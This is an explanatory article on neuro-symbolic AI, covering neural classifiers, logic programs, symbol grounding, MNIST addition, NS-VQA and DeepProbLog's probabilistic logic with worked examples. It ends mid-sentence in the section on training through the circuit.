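# Combining Neural Perception with Symbolic Domain Knowledge

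## What are neural perception and symbolic knowledge, and why join them?

Neuro-symbolic AI is a field of research that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. A neural network is a large numerical function whose parameters a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. "Neural perception" is the ability of such networks to turn photographs, recordings and text into predictions. In symbolic reasoning, a person writes facts and rules in a formal language, and a program derives what follows from them. Domain knowledge is the set of rules, constraints or programs that people write about a task in advance. To follow the traffic code, for example, a self-driving car needs both perception, to spot a pedestrian in a dashcam image, and domain knowledge, which in this case is the code itself.

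### Classifiers that learn from examples

A neural classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. For a handwritten digit, the input might be a 28 by 28 grid of grey values and the classes the ten digits. Layers of arithmetic turn the 784 values into ten scores, one for each class. The last step, the softmax, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials to give probabilities. With three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Manhaeve, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic AI*, compare such a classifier to a table of conditional probabilities. The table would need a row for every possible image, which is impossible in practice. The network can replace it because similar images tend to have similar probabilities.

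Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If the second class was correct in the example above, the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. Every step from pixels to loss is a smooth function, so calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. These slopes together form the gradient, which backpropagation computes in one backward pass through the network. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its slope, then repeats the process on more examples.

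If the three scores are themselves treated as the parameters, their slopes are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09 (the probability of each class, minus 1 for the correct one). A step of size 1 changes the scores to about 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, and raises the probability of the correct class from 0.24 to 0.55. In a real network, training computes slopes for the weights of every layer. Gradient descent needs a differentiable loss. Where a small change in a parameter doesn't change the loss, the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves that parameter as it is.

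### Programs that deduce

A logic program consists of facts and rules. Here is a tiny one in the notation of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. Its rules come from a simplified driving task that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use as their running example:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
red_light.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The first two lines are rules and the third is a fact. To find out whether `stop` holds, a reasoner looks for rules that have `stop` on the left. One requires `pedestrian`, which no fact or rule supplies, so that attempt fails. The other requires `red_light`, which is a fact, so `stop` follows. Without that fact, the reasoner would take `stop` to be false, because logic programs treat whatever they cannot derive as false, a convention called negation as failure. This convention suits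 a complete database but is risky on a road, where a missing fact may only mean that nobody entered it.

Rules can also contain variables, which Prolog marks with capital letters:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2.
```

The commas mean "and". Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z equals N1 + N2. Given that one image shows a 3 and another a 5, the reasoner substitutes these facts into the rule and derives that the pair adds up to 8. The same rule applies to any pair of digit images.

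### Strengths and weaknesses

If the facts and rules are true, a conclusion deduced from them is also true, even on unfamiliar inputs, and the chain of steps explains it. People can also reuse a rule in another program without retraining anything. Good rules are hard to get, though. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, observed that hand-built classifiers usually assume complete and correct knowledge, which is very hard to achieve for most real tasks. Thousands of interacting rules can be intolerably slow to run, and as the interactions multiply, it becomes hard to predict the effect of changing one rule. Rules also need symbols to work on, and nobody has a workable set of hand-written rules for recognizing a 3 from an image's 784 grey values.

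Neural networks handle noisy, high-dimensional input well, and the same training method works for digits, speech or X-rays, but they need a lot of data. Towell and Shavlik noted that even a large collection of examples may contain few or no instances of uncommon cases, so a purely example-based learner handles those badly. A network's output is also not guaranteed to satisfy even a simple constraint. In their 2022 chapter, Manhaeve and colleagues added that networks give no justification for their answers, that domain experts cannot modify them, and that they can fail badly when a problem takes more reasoning steps than the training examples did.

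The last complaint is weaker now, because large networks reason far better than they did in 2022. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But it pairs a language model with a theorem prover, so the certainty of its results still comes from the symbolic part.

### Hand-fed symbols and the first hybrids

Early AI left perception to people. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied hundreds of hand-written rules to a narrow specialty. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules, performed as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. Its inputs were laboratory results, patient histories and doctors' observations, all of which people had already interpreted. XCON, which configured VAX computers, cut a job of up to 90 days to about 90 minutes. Expert systems still disappointed, because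 their rules were hard to extract from experts and hard to maintain, and the systems broke down on cases outside their specialty.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave the problem of connecting symbols to the world its lasting name. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more symbols and never to their meanings. A rule-based program is in the same position, since it manipulates symbols by their shape alone and its users supply their meaning. Harnad proposed tying elementary symbols to sensory input. A neural network was a natural candidate for this because it could learn which features of an image reliably go with which name. Other symbols could then be built from the grounded ones by rule. For example, someone who could recognise horses and stripes, and who knew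 that "zebra" means "horse" and "stripes", could recognise a zebra on first sight.

Harnad's sketch differs from later work in two ways. Harnad rejected a separate symbolic module with perception plugged into it, which is roughly how most neuro-symbolic systems now work. Harnad's network also learned from feedback on the names themselves, such as being given the name "horse" when shown a horse.

Working hybrids appeared at about the same time. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, started with roughly correct rules for finding certain boundaries in DNA. Their system, KBANN, turns each rule into a unit of a neural network. For the rule "A if B, C and D but not E", the links from B, C and D get a weight of 4, the link from E gets −4, and the unit's threshold is 10. When the conditions hold, the input is 12 and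 the unit's output is about 0.88. When one of them fails, the input drops to 8 or less and the output to 0.12 or less. The network therefore starts out reproducing the rules, and backpropagation then corrects them by adjusting the weights to fit the examples.

Towell and Shavlik tested this on promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The starting rules, drawn from the biological literature, recognised none of the 53 promoters, but they still pointed the network to the right places in the sequence. KBANN came within five percentage points of its final error rate after about 15 training examples, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. The advantage shrank as data accumulated. On the DNA boundary task, with the largest training set, KBANN finished two points behind the ordinary network, possibly because the rules kept it from reaching a very different and better solution.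 KBANN's perception task was also easy because its input, a string of the letters A, G, C and T, was already symbolic.

### Reading digits from their sums

The MNIST addition task again requires perception. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced it along with a programming language of the same name for joining neural networks to probabilistic rules. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two such images and the sum of their digits, such as a picture of a 3, a picture of a 5, and the number 8. The system is given the addition rule but must learn to recognize the digits, which are not labeled individually.

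The task has become the field's common benchmark. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses a version with 54,000 training pairs, 6,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. *XLOG* (2026), an engine that runs such programs on graphics processors, expresses the task in two rules, one that connects the network to the digits and one that adds them.

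Its structure recurs in most of the systems that researchers have built for tasks of this type. Marconato and colleagues describe them in two parts. A concept extractor, normally a neural network, maps the raw input to probabilities over concepts, which are discrete, named properties of the input such as "the left digit is a 3" or "there is a pedestrian". An inference layer then derives the final answer, the label, from the concepts by applying the domain knowledge. In MNIST addition the extractor produces ten probabilities for each image. If *a* and *b* are the two sets of probabilities, the inference layer can compute the probability of each sum *s* by adding up all the pairs of digits that produce it, a formula that *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a recent software implementation, states as

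P(sum = s) = Σ aᵢ · bₖ, over all digits i and k with i + k = s.

Suppose the first image is a 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 0 with probability 0.2 and a 1 with probability 0.6. Then a sum of 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Manhaeve and colleagues measured the benefit of the rule in 2022 by comparing this arrangement with an ordinary network that sorts pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, accuracy was 97.2% with the rule and 93.5% without it. With 3,000 pairs it was 92.2% and 78.3%, and with 300 pairs it was 67.2% and 23.6%, although the 67.2% has a spread of 25 points either way. Besides not knowing arithmetic, the ordinary network was at some disadvantage because it had to work out that its input consisted of two separate digits. The 2018 experiments included a fairer rival that processed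 each image separately with shared layers. It learned faster and ended up more accurate than the simpler network, but still trailed the system with the rule.

After training on single digits, the 2018 system could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program. Its accuracy fell somewhat because errors in reading individual digits compound, but the ordinary network could not handle numbers of varying length at all.

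### Labels without concepts

MNIST addition deliberately withholds the digit labels. Marconato and colleagues explain that such labels are normally missing in practice, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive, while final answers are often cheap to collect. For example, a driving log records that the car stopped but seldom records why. Unlike Harnad's network, which received feedback on names, the concept extractor therefore gets no direct feedback on its concepts and has to learn them from what the final labels and the rules imply.

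For digits and sums this is enough, but few other tasks work this way. Suppose one network reads both images and always reads the digit *a* as some digit f(a). If every pair of digits occurs in training, correct sums require f(a) + f(b) = a + b for all pairs. Two images of the same digit then give 2f(a) = 2a, so f(a) = a, and the only consistent reading that fits the labels is the right one.

### Four difficulties

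The two halves are hard to join because the extractor outputs probabilities, while the rules in the small program above accept only facts that are present or absent. For a given dashcam image, the extractor might output 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light, and the rules have no way to use these numbers. Training also requires passing the error in the predicted label back through the rules to work out which of the network's concept probabilities should change, and by how much.

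A reasoner that keeps all the probabilities can need much more computation as the number of concepts grows. Two digits allow only 100 combinations, but thirty yes-or-no concepts allow more than a billion, and each further concept doubles the number. Marconato and colleagues class this kind of exact calculation as intractable in the worst case, though cleverly rewriting the rules often greatly reduces the work.

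A system can compute everything correctly and still have learned the wrong concepts. A pedestrian and a red light both lead to `stop`, so a network that swaps the two can get every label right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The swap causes errors when someone reuses the concepts under a different rule, such as one that lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light if there are no pedestrians. It also makes the car's explanations wrong, because the car would report a red light when there is only a person crossing.

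Someone also has to write the rules, which can be difficult. The rule for addition takes one line, and everybody agrees on it. For the promoters, a biologist had to compile rules from published research, and those rules were useless as a classifier until training corrected them. In 2022, Manhaeve and colleagues listed this among the field's open challenges, noting that many systems assume the user supplies the logical structure, but in many areas no user can.

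## Why not pass a network's output straight to a logical reasoner?

The most direct way to join a concept extractor to a set of rules is to write its top guess for each concept as a fact, then run the rules on these facts as on any others. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to an image being a 3, the program receives the line `digit(image1, 3).` and applies the addition rule to it. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, call the step that turns the network's scores into symbols the grounding function. The simplest grounding function is the argmax, which returns the class with the highest score and discards the scores.

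This hard hand-over is easy to build because the network and the reasoner can both be standard, unmodified software. But it loses information when the network's output passes to the reasoner.

### What the top guess leaves out

Suppose a network reads a digit from each of two images and a logic program adds them. The first image is smudged, and the network gives 0.51 to "3" and 0.49 to "8". The second is clean, and "5" gets 0.99. If the network passes on only the most probable digits, 3 and 5, the program derives a sum of 8 with no indication that "8" was almost as likely as "3" for the first image. With the full probabilities, a sum of 8 has a probability of about 0.50 and a sum of 13 about 0.49, which shows that the first image is worth rechecking.

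The hard hand-over can also give an answer that is probably wrong. Suppose the driving network outputs 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.4 for a red light. Both are below 0.5, so neither becomes a fact, and `stop` comes out false. But if the two are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. A lower cutoff would make `stop` true here, but a cutoff applied to each concept separately cannot distinguish one weak signal from two, and the rule depends on both concepts together.

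The choice of cutoff matters a lot. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) describes a system for a simulated robot that stacks objects on a table. Its network attaches a confidence to relations such as "object 1 is on object 2". With one fixed cutoff for all relations, the resulting facts had an F1 score of 0.28. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections.) With a cutoff of 0.5 for "on" and 0.3 for most of the others, the score was 0.68. The planner also keeps the confidences and uses an action to look closer when they are too low. Wu and Yu report that this raised success rates by 4.7 to 10%, but they ran only 50 trials per goal, so the lower end of that range could be chance.

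### Small errors add up

To add two N-digit numbers, a network must read 2N digits correctly. If it reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability 0.99 to the power 2N. In *A-NeSI*, van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) used this formula as a benchmark for their system, which learns to read digits from sums alone. At test time, the system can pass its top guesses straight to an ordinary adder.

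| Digits per number | Images to read | All digits right, at 99% each | Correct sums, A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| 15 | 30 | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 100 | 36.6% | not tested |

The formula slightly underestimates accuracy because misreadings can cancel out. For example, a network that misreads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s still gets the right sum. Even so, the measured figures follow the formula closely. To get nine out of ten 50-digit sums right, a network would have to read about 99.9% of single digits correctly.

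A reasoner that keeps the probabilities has the same problem, because it depends on the same network. But if the network's probabilities are accurate, it can assign a probability of roughly 0.74 to a 15-digit sum, whereas the hard version presents every sum as certain. Taking the argmax did not noticeably hurt accuracy at test time. DeepProbLog, the 2018 system that keeps all the probabilities, reached 97.2% on one-digit sums and 95.2% on two-digit sums, no better than A-NeSI's top guesses. MNIST digits are clean, and a well-trained network rarely gives two digits similar probabilities.

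How much an error matters depends on the rule. When adding numbers, a single misread digit makes the sum wrong, but a missed pedestrian doesn't change the conclusion of the `stop` rule when the light is red.

### A wrong answer that teaches nothing

The more serious problem arises in training. Suppose that, early in training, the network sees images of a 3 and a 5, labeled only with their sum, 8. It scores the first image 2.0 for "8" and 1.9 for "3", with negligible scores for the other digits, and reads the second image correctly. The argmax passes an 8 and a 5 to the program, which returns 13 instead of 8. If a small weight change in the right direction raises the score for "3" to 1.95, the top guess is still "8" and the program still returns 13. Any loss computed from that answer is unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not update the weights.

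The answer changes only when the two scores cross, and it jumps there, so it has no slope at that point either. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) explains that, for discrete solvers in general, the gradient exists almost everywhere but is zero, which makes it useless for optimization. AbdAlmageed (2026), in *SoftReason*, calls the break between perception and reasoning a "gradient gap" and notes that it keeps the reasoning from shaping what the perception part learns.

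If we keep the probabilities, the same adjustment raises the network's probability for "3" in the first image from 0.475 to 0.488, and the probability of the correct sum rises with it. A loss based on the probability of the correct sum therefore has a nonzero gradient. The next section covers neural predicates, a systematic way to build such a loss.

The reasoner does not have to be differentiable. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that it does among the field's common misconceptions. Training needs a useful gradient for the network's parameters, and there are several ways to get one from a reasoner that works only with true and false. For instance, the 2019 work on solvers replaces the step-shaped function with a continuous one that runs between the steps. A setting controls the trade-off between staying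 close to the original function and having a more informative slope.

Another way is trial and error. In the REINFORCE method, the network samples a guess instead of always taking the top one, the program computes the answer, and training makes guesses that led to a correct answer more likely. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the resulting gradient estimates are right on average but vary a lot. The method also has difficulty with long problems. By a rough calculation, if the true digits and the network's guesses are both uniformly random, a guess at two single digits gives the right sum about one time in 15. For two four-digit numbers it is about one time in 15,000, so an untrained network would almost never receive a reward.

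### Things the rules have no word for

Every rule set has a fixed vocabulary. A digit reader has ten classes, and the softmax divides a total probability of 1 among them whatever the picture shows. It might well classify a handwritten letter B as an 8, which the adder would then include in its sum. The driving rules have symbols for pedestrians and traffic lights but none for a police officer with a raised hand. Because the network's output cannot represent the officer, negation as failure makes `stop` false and the car keeps driving.

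Keeping the probabilities does not help with a missing symbol, because they cover only the symbols already on the list. Someone has to add the symbol, write rules for it and teach the network to recognize it. AbdAlmageed observes that even systems with differentiable logic usually take their symbols and rules as fixed inputs. Mistakes in passing the network's output to the reasoner have a similar effect, because no rule can use a fact lost at that step.

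### With concept labels, the simple design works

The zero gradient matters only if the network is trained on the final answer. If each training image is labeled with its concepts, the loss can compare the network's probabilities with those labels directly, and no gradient has to pass back through the rules. Bembenek and Murray describe an ideal training method as one with access to the true symbol for every input, which concept labels provide. They also point out that once a network predicts the correct symbols, replacing a + b with a − b turns an addition system into a subtraction system without further training.

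The best-known early demonstration used CLEVR (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of 100,000 computer-generated images and about a million questions about them. Each image shows three to ten objects, which come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The objects are deliberately plain so that the difficulty lies in the reasoning, and Johnson and colleagues worked to remove statistical cues that would let a network answer without reasoning. Every image comes with a full list of its objects, and every question with a small program that computes the answer. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them.

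Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system, NS-VQA, with three parts:

- A scene parser turns the image into a table of objects. One network outlines each object and assigns it to one of 48 classes, such as "blue rubber cube", and another estimates its position. The parser drops any candidate object that scores below 0.9.
- A question parser, a network for translating sequences, turns the question into a program.
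- An executor, written in ordinary Python, runs the program on the table.

The scene parser learned from 4,000 images in which every object was outlined and labelled, and was not trained on the answers to questions. The question parser was trained first on 270 questions paired with their programs, then with REINFORCE on questions paired only with answers.

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly, against 92.6% for people. MAC, the best purely neural model that used no program labels, scored 98.9%, about one point below NS-VQA. NS-VQA had a clearer advantage in data efficiency, since it also reached 99.8% with only 9,000 question–answer pairs when it had more annotated programs to learn from. But it needed enough of those programs, and its accuracy was 89.5% with 180 and 74.4% with 90.

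NS-VQA's weak spot was perception, as shown by its results on CoGenT, a variant of the CLEVR dataset. In the training half of CoGenT, cubes are only grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan. In the other half, the colours are swapped. NS-VQA scored 99.8% on the first half but 63.9% on the second, below all four neural systems it was compared with (68.7% to 78.8%). Its attribute network had learned to infer shape from colour, so the executor applied the correct logic to the wrong shapes. Because the system's parts were separate, Yi and colleagues could fix this by training a new shape recognizer on grey-scale images and leaving the rest unchanged. The repaired system scored 98.4% on the second half without training on any examples from it.

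NS-VQA was also limited by its vocabulary. It answered no more than 67.8% of questions correctly when people wrote them freely about the same CLEVR images. Johnson and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on CLEVR but fail to generalize to real settings. Some of NS-VQA's knowledge was of this kind, including its 48 object classes and an executor designed around the dataset's operations.

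The design is still in use. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, adopt it as the simplest possible integration and report that it suffices when the concepts are supervised. A pretrained vision-language model reads the concepts after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Given two rows of handwritten digits, it might return "640, 280", and a circuit compiled from the rules of addition then computes 920. The circuit applies the same rule to any number of digits, whereas models that Chen and colleagues trained end to end on small images failed on images with more objects.

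### How few labels are enough?

CLEVR's concept labels are generated automatically, because the program that draws the images records what it drew. Photographs come with no such record. Marra and colleagues treat the need for labels as a tradeoff, since labelled concepts have a clear meaning that people can inspect, but a system that needs them cannot learn from final answers alone.

Two systems from 2026 try to reduce the number of labels needed. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) presents SlotVAE, which divides an image's features among ten "slots", each meant to hold one object, and learns to reconstruct the image from them. Reconstruction needs no labels, so the system can train on all 70,000 CLEVR training images. Separate parts of each slot's code stand for shape, colour, size, material and position, and a small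 labelled share of the images is used to match those parts to the right names. After training, the argmax turns each slot into facts such as `color(obj_1, red)`. The table gives concept accuracy on CLEVR for different shares of labelled images, compared with blind guessing.

| Images labelled | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 88% | 84% | 71% | 22% |
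| 5% | 96% | 90% | 81% | 44% |
| 15% | 97% | 94% | 84% | 79% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 91% |

With 1% of the labels, or 700 images, the system learned size and material fairly well and colour hardly at all. The rules were not given in these experiments, so a program called Popper used the network's facts to search for a rule that separated positive from negative examples. The number of labels it needed depended on the rule. With 1% of the labels, it found "contains a yellow sphere" but ran out of time on "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which it could solve only with around 25%. "A blue sphere in front of a yellow cube", which also depends on position, took 75%.

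With 15% of the labels, Popper got a perfect score on several such rules, although the network still misnamed about a fifth of the colours. The score presumably means that Popper found the right rule, but even the right rule can give the wrong answer when the network misreads an image. Popper also scored zero on "exactly two metal objects", even with the true concepts as input. A decision tree, a simpler kind of learner, got a perfect score on that rule from the true concepts, so Popper failed because it could not express the rule.

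In a harder test on photographs of skin lesions, the rule "melanoma on the back" needed both the diagnosis and the body part to be right. With up to half of the images labelled, some networks diagnosed 81 to 88% of lesions correctly, but they were poor at identifying the body part, and the learned rule had an F1 score near zero in most cases. The same learners scored about 1.0 when given the true concepts.

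The second system, D-OCB, comes from the same group (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026, *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*). It keeps the slots and the redrawing but adds a penalty when the codes for different concepts are correlated, to make it harder for the network to infer shape from colour. During training, D-OCB also moves capacity from concepts it has already learned to those it is learning more slowly. It identified 93.8% of CLEVR concepts correctly on average with 15% of labels and 77.1% with 1%, where colour was again the weakest at 36.7%.

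The group then tested it on CLEVR-Hans3, a task with three classes of scene in which the training images contain misleading regularities that the test images lack. An ordinary network got 100% in training and 70.3% on the test. D-OCB, with a separate logic-based learner on top, got 97.0% with 5% of the concept labels, or about 450 images. Two systems trained end to end with all the labels got 97.5% and 97.4%. The paper also gives a figure of "as little as 1%" of the labels, but at 1% the test accuracy was 71.2% (±18 points), about the same as the ordinary network. On the seven-class version of the task, D-OCB got 78.6% with 1% of the labels and 89.1% with 15%, while the same learner got 93.6% with perfect concepts.

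Much of the saving in labels came from pretraining. These figures are for a version of D-OCB that starts from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a very large image collection. When D-OCB started from a plain network without pretraining, it reached only 72.5% on the three-class task with 15% of the labels and needed 75% of them to reach 97.3%.

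## How does probabilistic logic programming join a network to rules?

Probabilistic logic programming supplies the useful gradient that true-or-false rules lack. Facts can have probabilities, and the program computes the probability of each conclusion from the facts it depends on. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, trace the approach to David Poole and Taisuke Sato, who added probabilistic facts to Prolog in the early 1990s. Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends, in 2007.

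### Facts with probabilities

The usual example is a burglar alarm. In ProbLog, a number and two colons in front of a fact give its probability:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.4::hears(john).
0.5::hears(mary).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(Person) :- hears(Person), alarm.
```

An earthquake or a burglary sets off the alarm, and anyone who hears it calls. ProbLog treats the four facts as independent, like tosses of four biased coins. Once every coin has landed, an ordinary logic program remains, and the rules settle everything else. A possible world is one such outcome together with all its consequences. Its probability is

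P(world) = ∏ pᵢ over the true facts × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) over the false facts.

Suppose there is a burglary but no earthquake, and Mary hears the alarm but John does not. This world has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024, and in it the rules derive `alarm` and `calls(mary)`.

The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. Whether John hears anything doesn't affect `calls(mary)`, so that leaves three facts and eight worlds to consider.

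| Earthquake | Burglary | Mary hears | Probability | Mary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.36 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.36 | no |
| yes | no | no | 0.09 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.09 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.04 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.04 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.01 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.01 | yes |

Mary calls in three of them, with total probability 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. More simply, the alarm stays silent only if neither cause occurs, so the probability that she calls is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

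Adding up the probabilities of derivations instead of worlds can give too high a result. Mary calls if there is an earthquake and she hears the alarm (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10), or if there is a burglary and she hears it (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). The sum, 0.15, counts the world with both causes twice. An exact method has to avoid this double counting, however many derivations there are.

Conclusions drawn from independent facts can depend on each other. John calls with probability 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112. If the two calls were independent, both would happen with probability of about 0.016. The actual probability is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056, more than three times as high, because both calls depend on the same alarm. Programmers can express many statistical dependencies this way, including those in any Bayesian network over yes-or-no variables.

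A handwritten digit needs one more construct, since an image cannot be both a 3 and a 5. ProbLog has annotated disjunctions for this, in which semicolons separate alternatives that exclude one another:

```
0.4::earthquake(none); 0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe).
```

### The neural predicate

In ProbLog a person writes the probabilities into the program. DeepProbLog lets a neural network compute them. This is the whole program for MNIST addition:

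```
nn(m_digit, [Image], Digit, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(Image, Digit).
addition(Left, Right, Sum) :- digit(Left, A), digit(Right, B), Sum is A + B.
```

The first line declares `digit` as a neural predicate, a logical statement whose probability comes from a network. `m_digit` is the name of the network, `Image` is its input, and `Digit` is its output, which must be one of the ten listed digits. The second line is the familiar addition rule. When the program needs `digit` for a particular image, DeepProbLog runs the network and uses its ten softmax outputs as the probabilities in an annotated disjunction. The result is an ordinary ProbLog program, with possible worlds and query probabilities defined exactly as before. The network can have any architecture, as long as its outputs are probabilities that sum to 1.

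The network and the rules are connected only through those ten numbers, so a programmer can replace either one without changing the other. In a 2019 workshop paper, Manhaeve and colleagues argued that a combined system should contain both of its parts as special cases. A DeepProbLog program without neural predicates is a ProbLog program, and if it has no probabilities either, it is a plain logic program. Training a program that consists only of a neural predicate amounts to ordinary classifier training.

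The design also inherits ProbLog's independence assumption. *DeepSWIP* (2026), an extension of the language, states explicitly that the network's choices, like the ordinary probabilistic facts, are treated as mutually independent. This is reasonable for two separate digit images, but less obviously so for two concepts read from the same blurry photograph, where whatever obscures one may obscure the other.

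### From a query to a probability

Suppose the network gives image 1 a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and gives image 2 a probability of 0.3 of being a 3 and 0.7 of being a 5. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in the extended version of the 2018 paper, describe four steps for calculating the probability that the two digits add up to 8.

The first step, called grounding, replaces the variables in the rules with actual values. It works backwards from the query and keeps only what could help to prove it. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0, so the digit 9 drops out straight away. In this example the network gives no probability to seven of the nine pairs, and what matters is

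```
0.8::digit(img1,3); 0.2::digit(img1,5).
0.3::digit(img2,3); 0.7::digit(img2,5).
addition(img1,img2,8) :- digit(img1,3), digit(img2,5).
addition(img1,img2,8) :- digit(img1,5), digit(img2,3).
```

Next, DeepProbLog turns the rules into a logical formula that is true exactly when the query is. Here the formula is (image 1 is 3 and image 2 is 5) or (image 1 is 5 and image 2 is 3). The query's probability is then the formula's weighted model count, which is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that make the formula true.

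Listing every assignment quickly becomes infeasible, so the third step, knowledge compilation, rewrites the formula as a circuit that gives the right probability when each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition. Multiplying is correct if the two parts share no facts, and adding is correct if the two alternatives can never both hold. The addition formula already meets both conditions, because image 1 cannot be a 3 and a 5 at once. The alarm formula does not, since an earthquake and a burglary can coincide. A compiler would rewrite "burglary or earthquake" as "burglary, or else no burglary but an earthquake". These alternatives cannot both hold, so the probability of an alarm is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

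In the last step, DeepProbLog puts the probabilities at the bottom of the circuit and works upwards, multiplying and adding. For the two images, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the sum is 8 with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

Compilation can take a lot of computation for larger programs, but the circuit is reusable because new images change only the numbers at the bottom, not the structure. In the 2019 version, Manhaeve and colleagues put placeholders in the queries instead of particular images, so all 30,000 training pairs needed only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

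*DPNL* (2026), an alternative for DeepProbLog programs, searches through the network's possible outputs. After fixing some of them, it uses Prolog to test whether the query could still succeed if every undecided fact were true. In a program without negation, extra facts never undo a conclusion, so if this test fails, no choice of the remaining outputs can make the query succeed. For example, when the target sum is 8, reading image 1 as a 9 rules out all ten readings of image 2.

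### How the sum trains the network

The probability of the sum is a formula in the network's outputs. Write a₃ and a₅ for the probabilities that image 1 is a 3 or a 5, and b₃ and b₅ for the same with image 2. Then

P(sum = 8) = a₃b₅ + a₅b₃.

The slope with respect to a₃ is b₅, or 0.7, which is the probability that the sum would be 8 if image 1 were certainly a 3. Likewise, the slope with respect to a₅ is b₃, or 0.3, which is the probability that the sum would be 8 if image 1 were certainly a 5.

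Nobody has to derive such slopes by hand, because the circuit can compute them along with the probability. The trick is to replace each number in the circuit with a pair, consisting of a probability *p* and a list *g* of its slopes with respect to the network's outputs. Pairs combine by the usual rules of calculus:

(p, g) ⊕ (q, h) = (p + q, g + h)

(p, g) ⊗ (q, h) = (pq, q·g + p·h)

A set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the familiar laws of arithmetic, but need not allow subtraction or division, is a semiring, and this one is the gradient semiring. In the example, the slopes stand in the order a₃, a₅, b₃, b₅:

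| Part of the circuit | Probability | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| image 1 is 3 | 0.8 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| image 1 is 5 | 0.2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| image 2 is 3 | 0.3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| image 2 is 5 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.56 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0.8 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.06 | 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| sum is 8 | 0.62 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 |

The same circuit can answer other questions if we change its arithmetic operations. Replacing addition with the maximum gives 0.56, the probability of the most likely explanation, 3 + 5. *Algebraic Model Counting* (2012) describes the general framework and lists satisfiability, shortest paths and gradients among its special cases.

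Training then continues into the network. With the cross-entropy loss, the example costs −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. For any weight θ in the network, the chain rule gives

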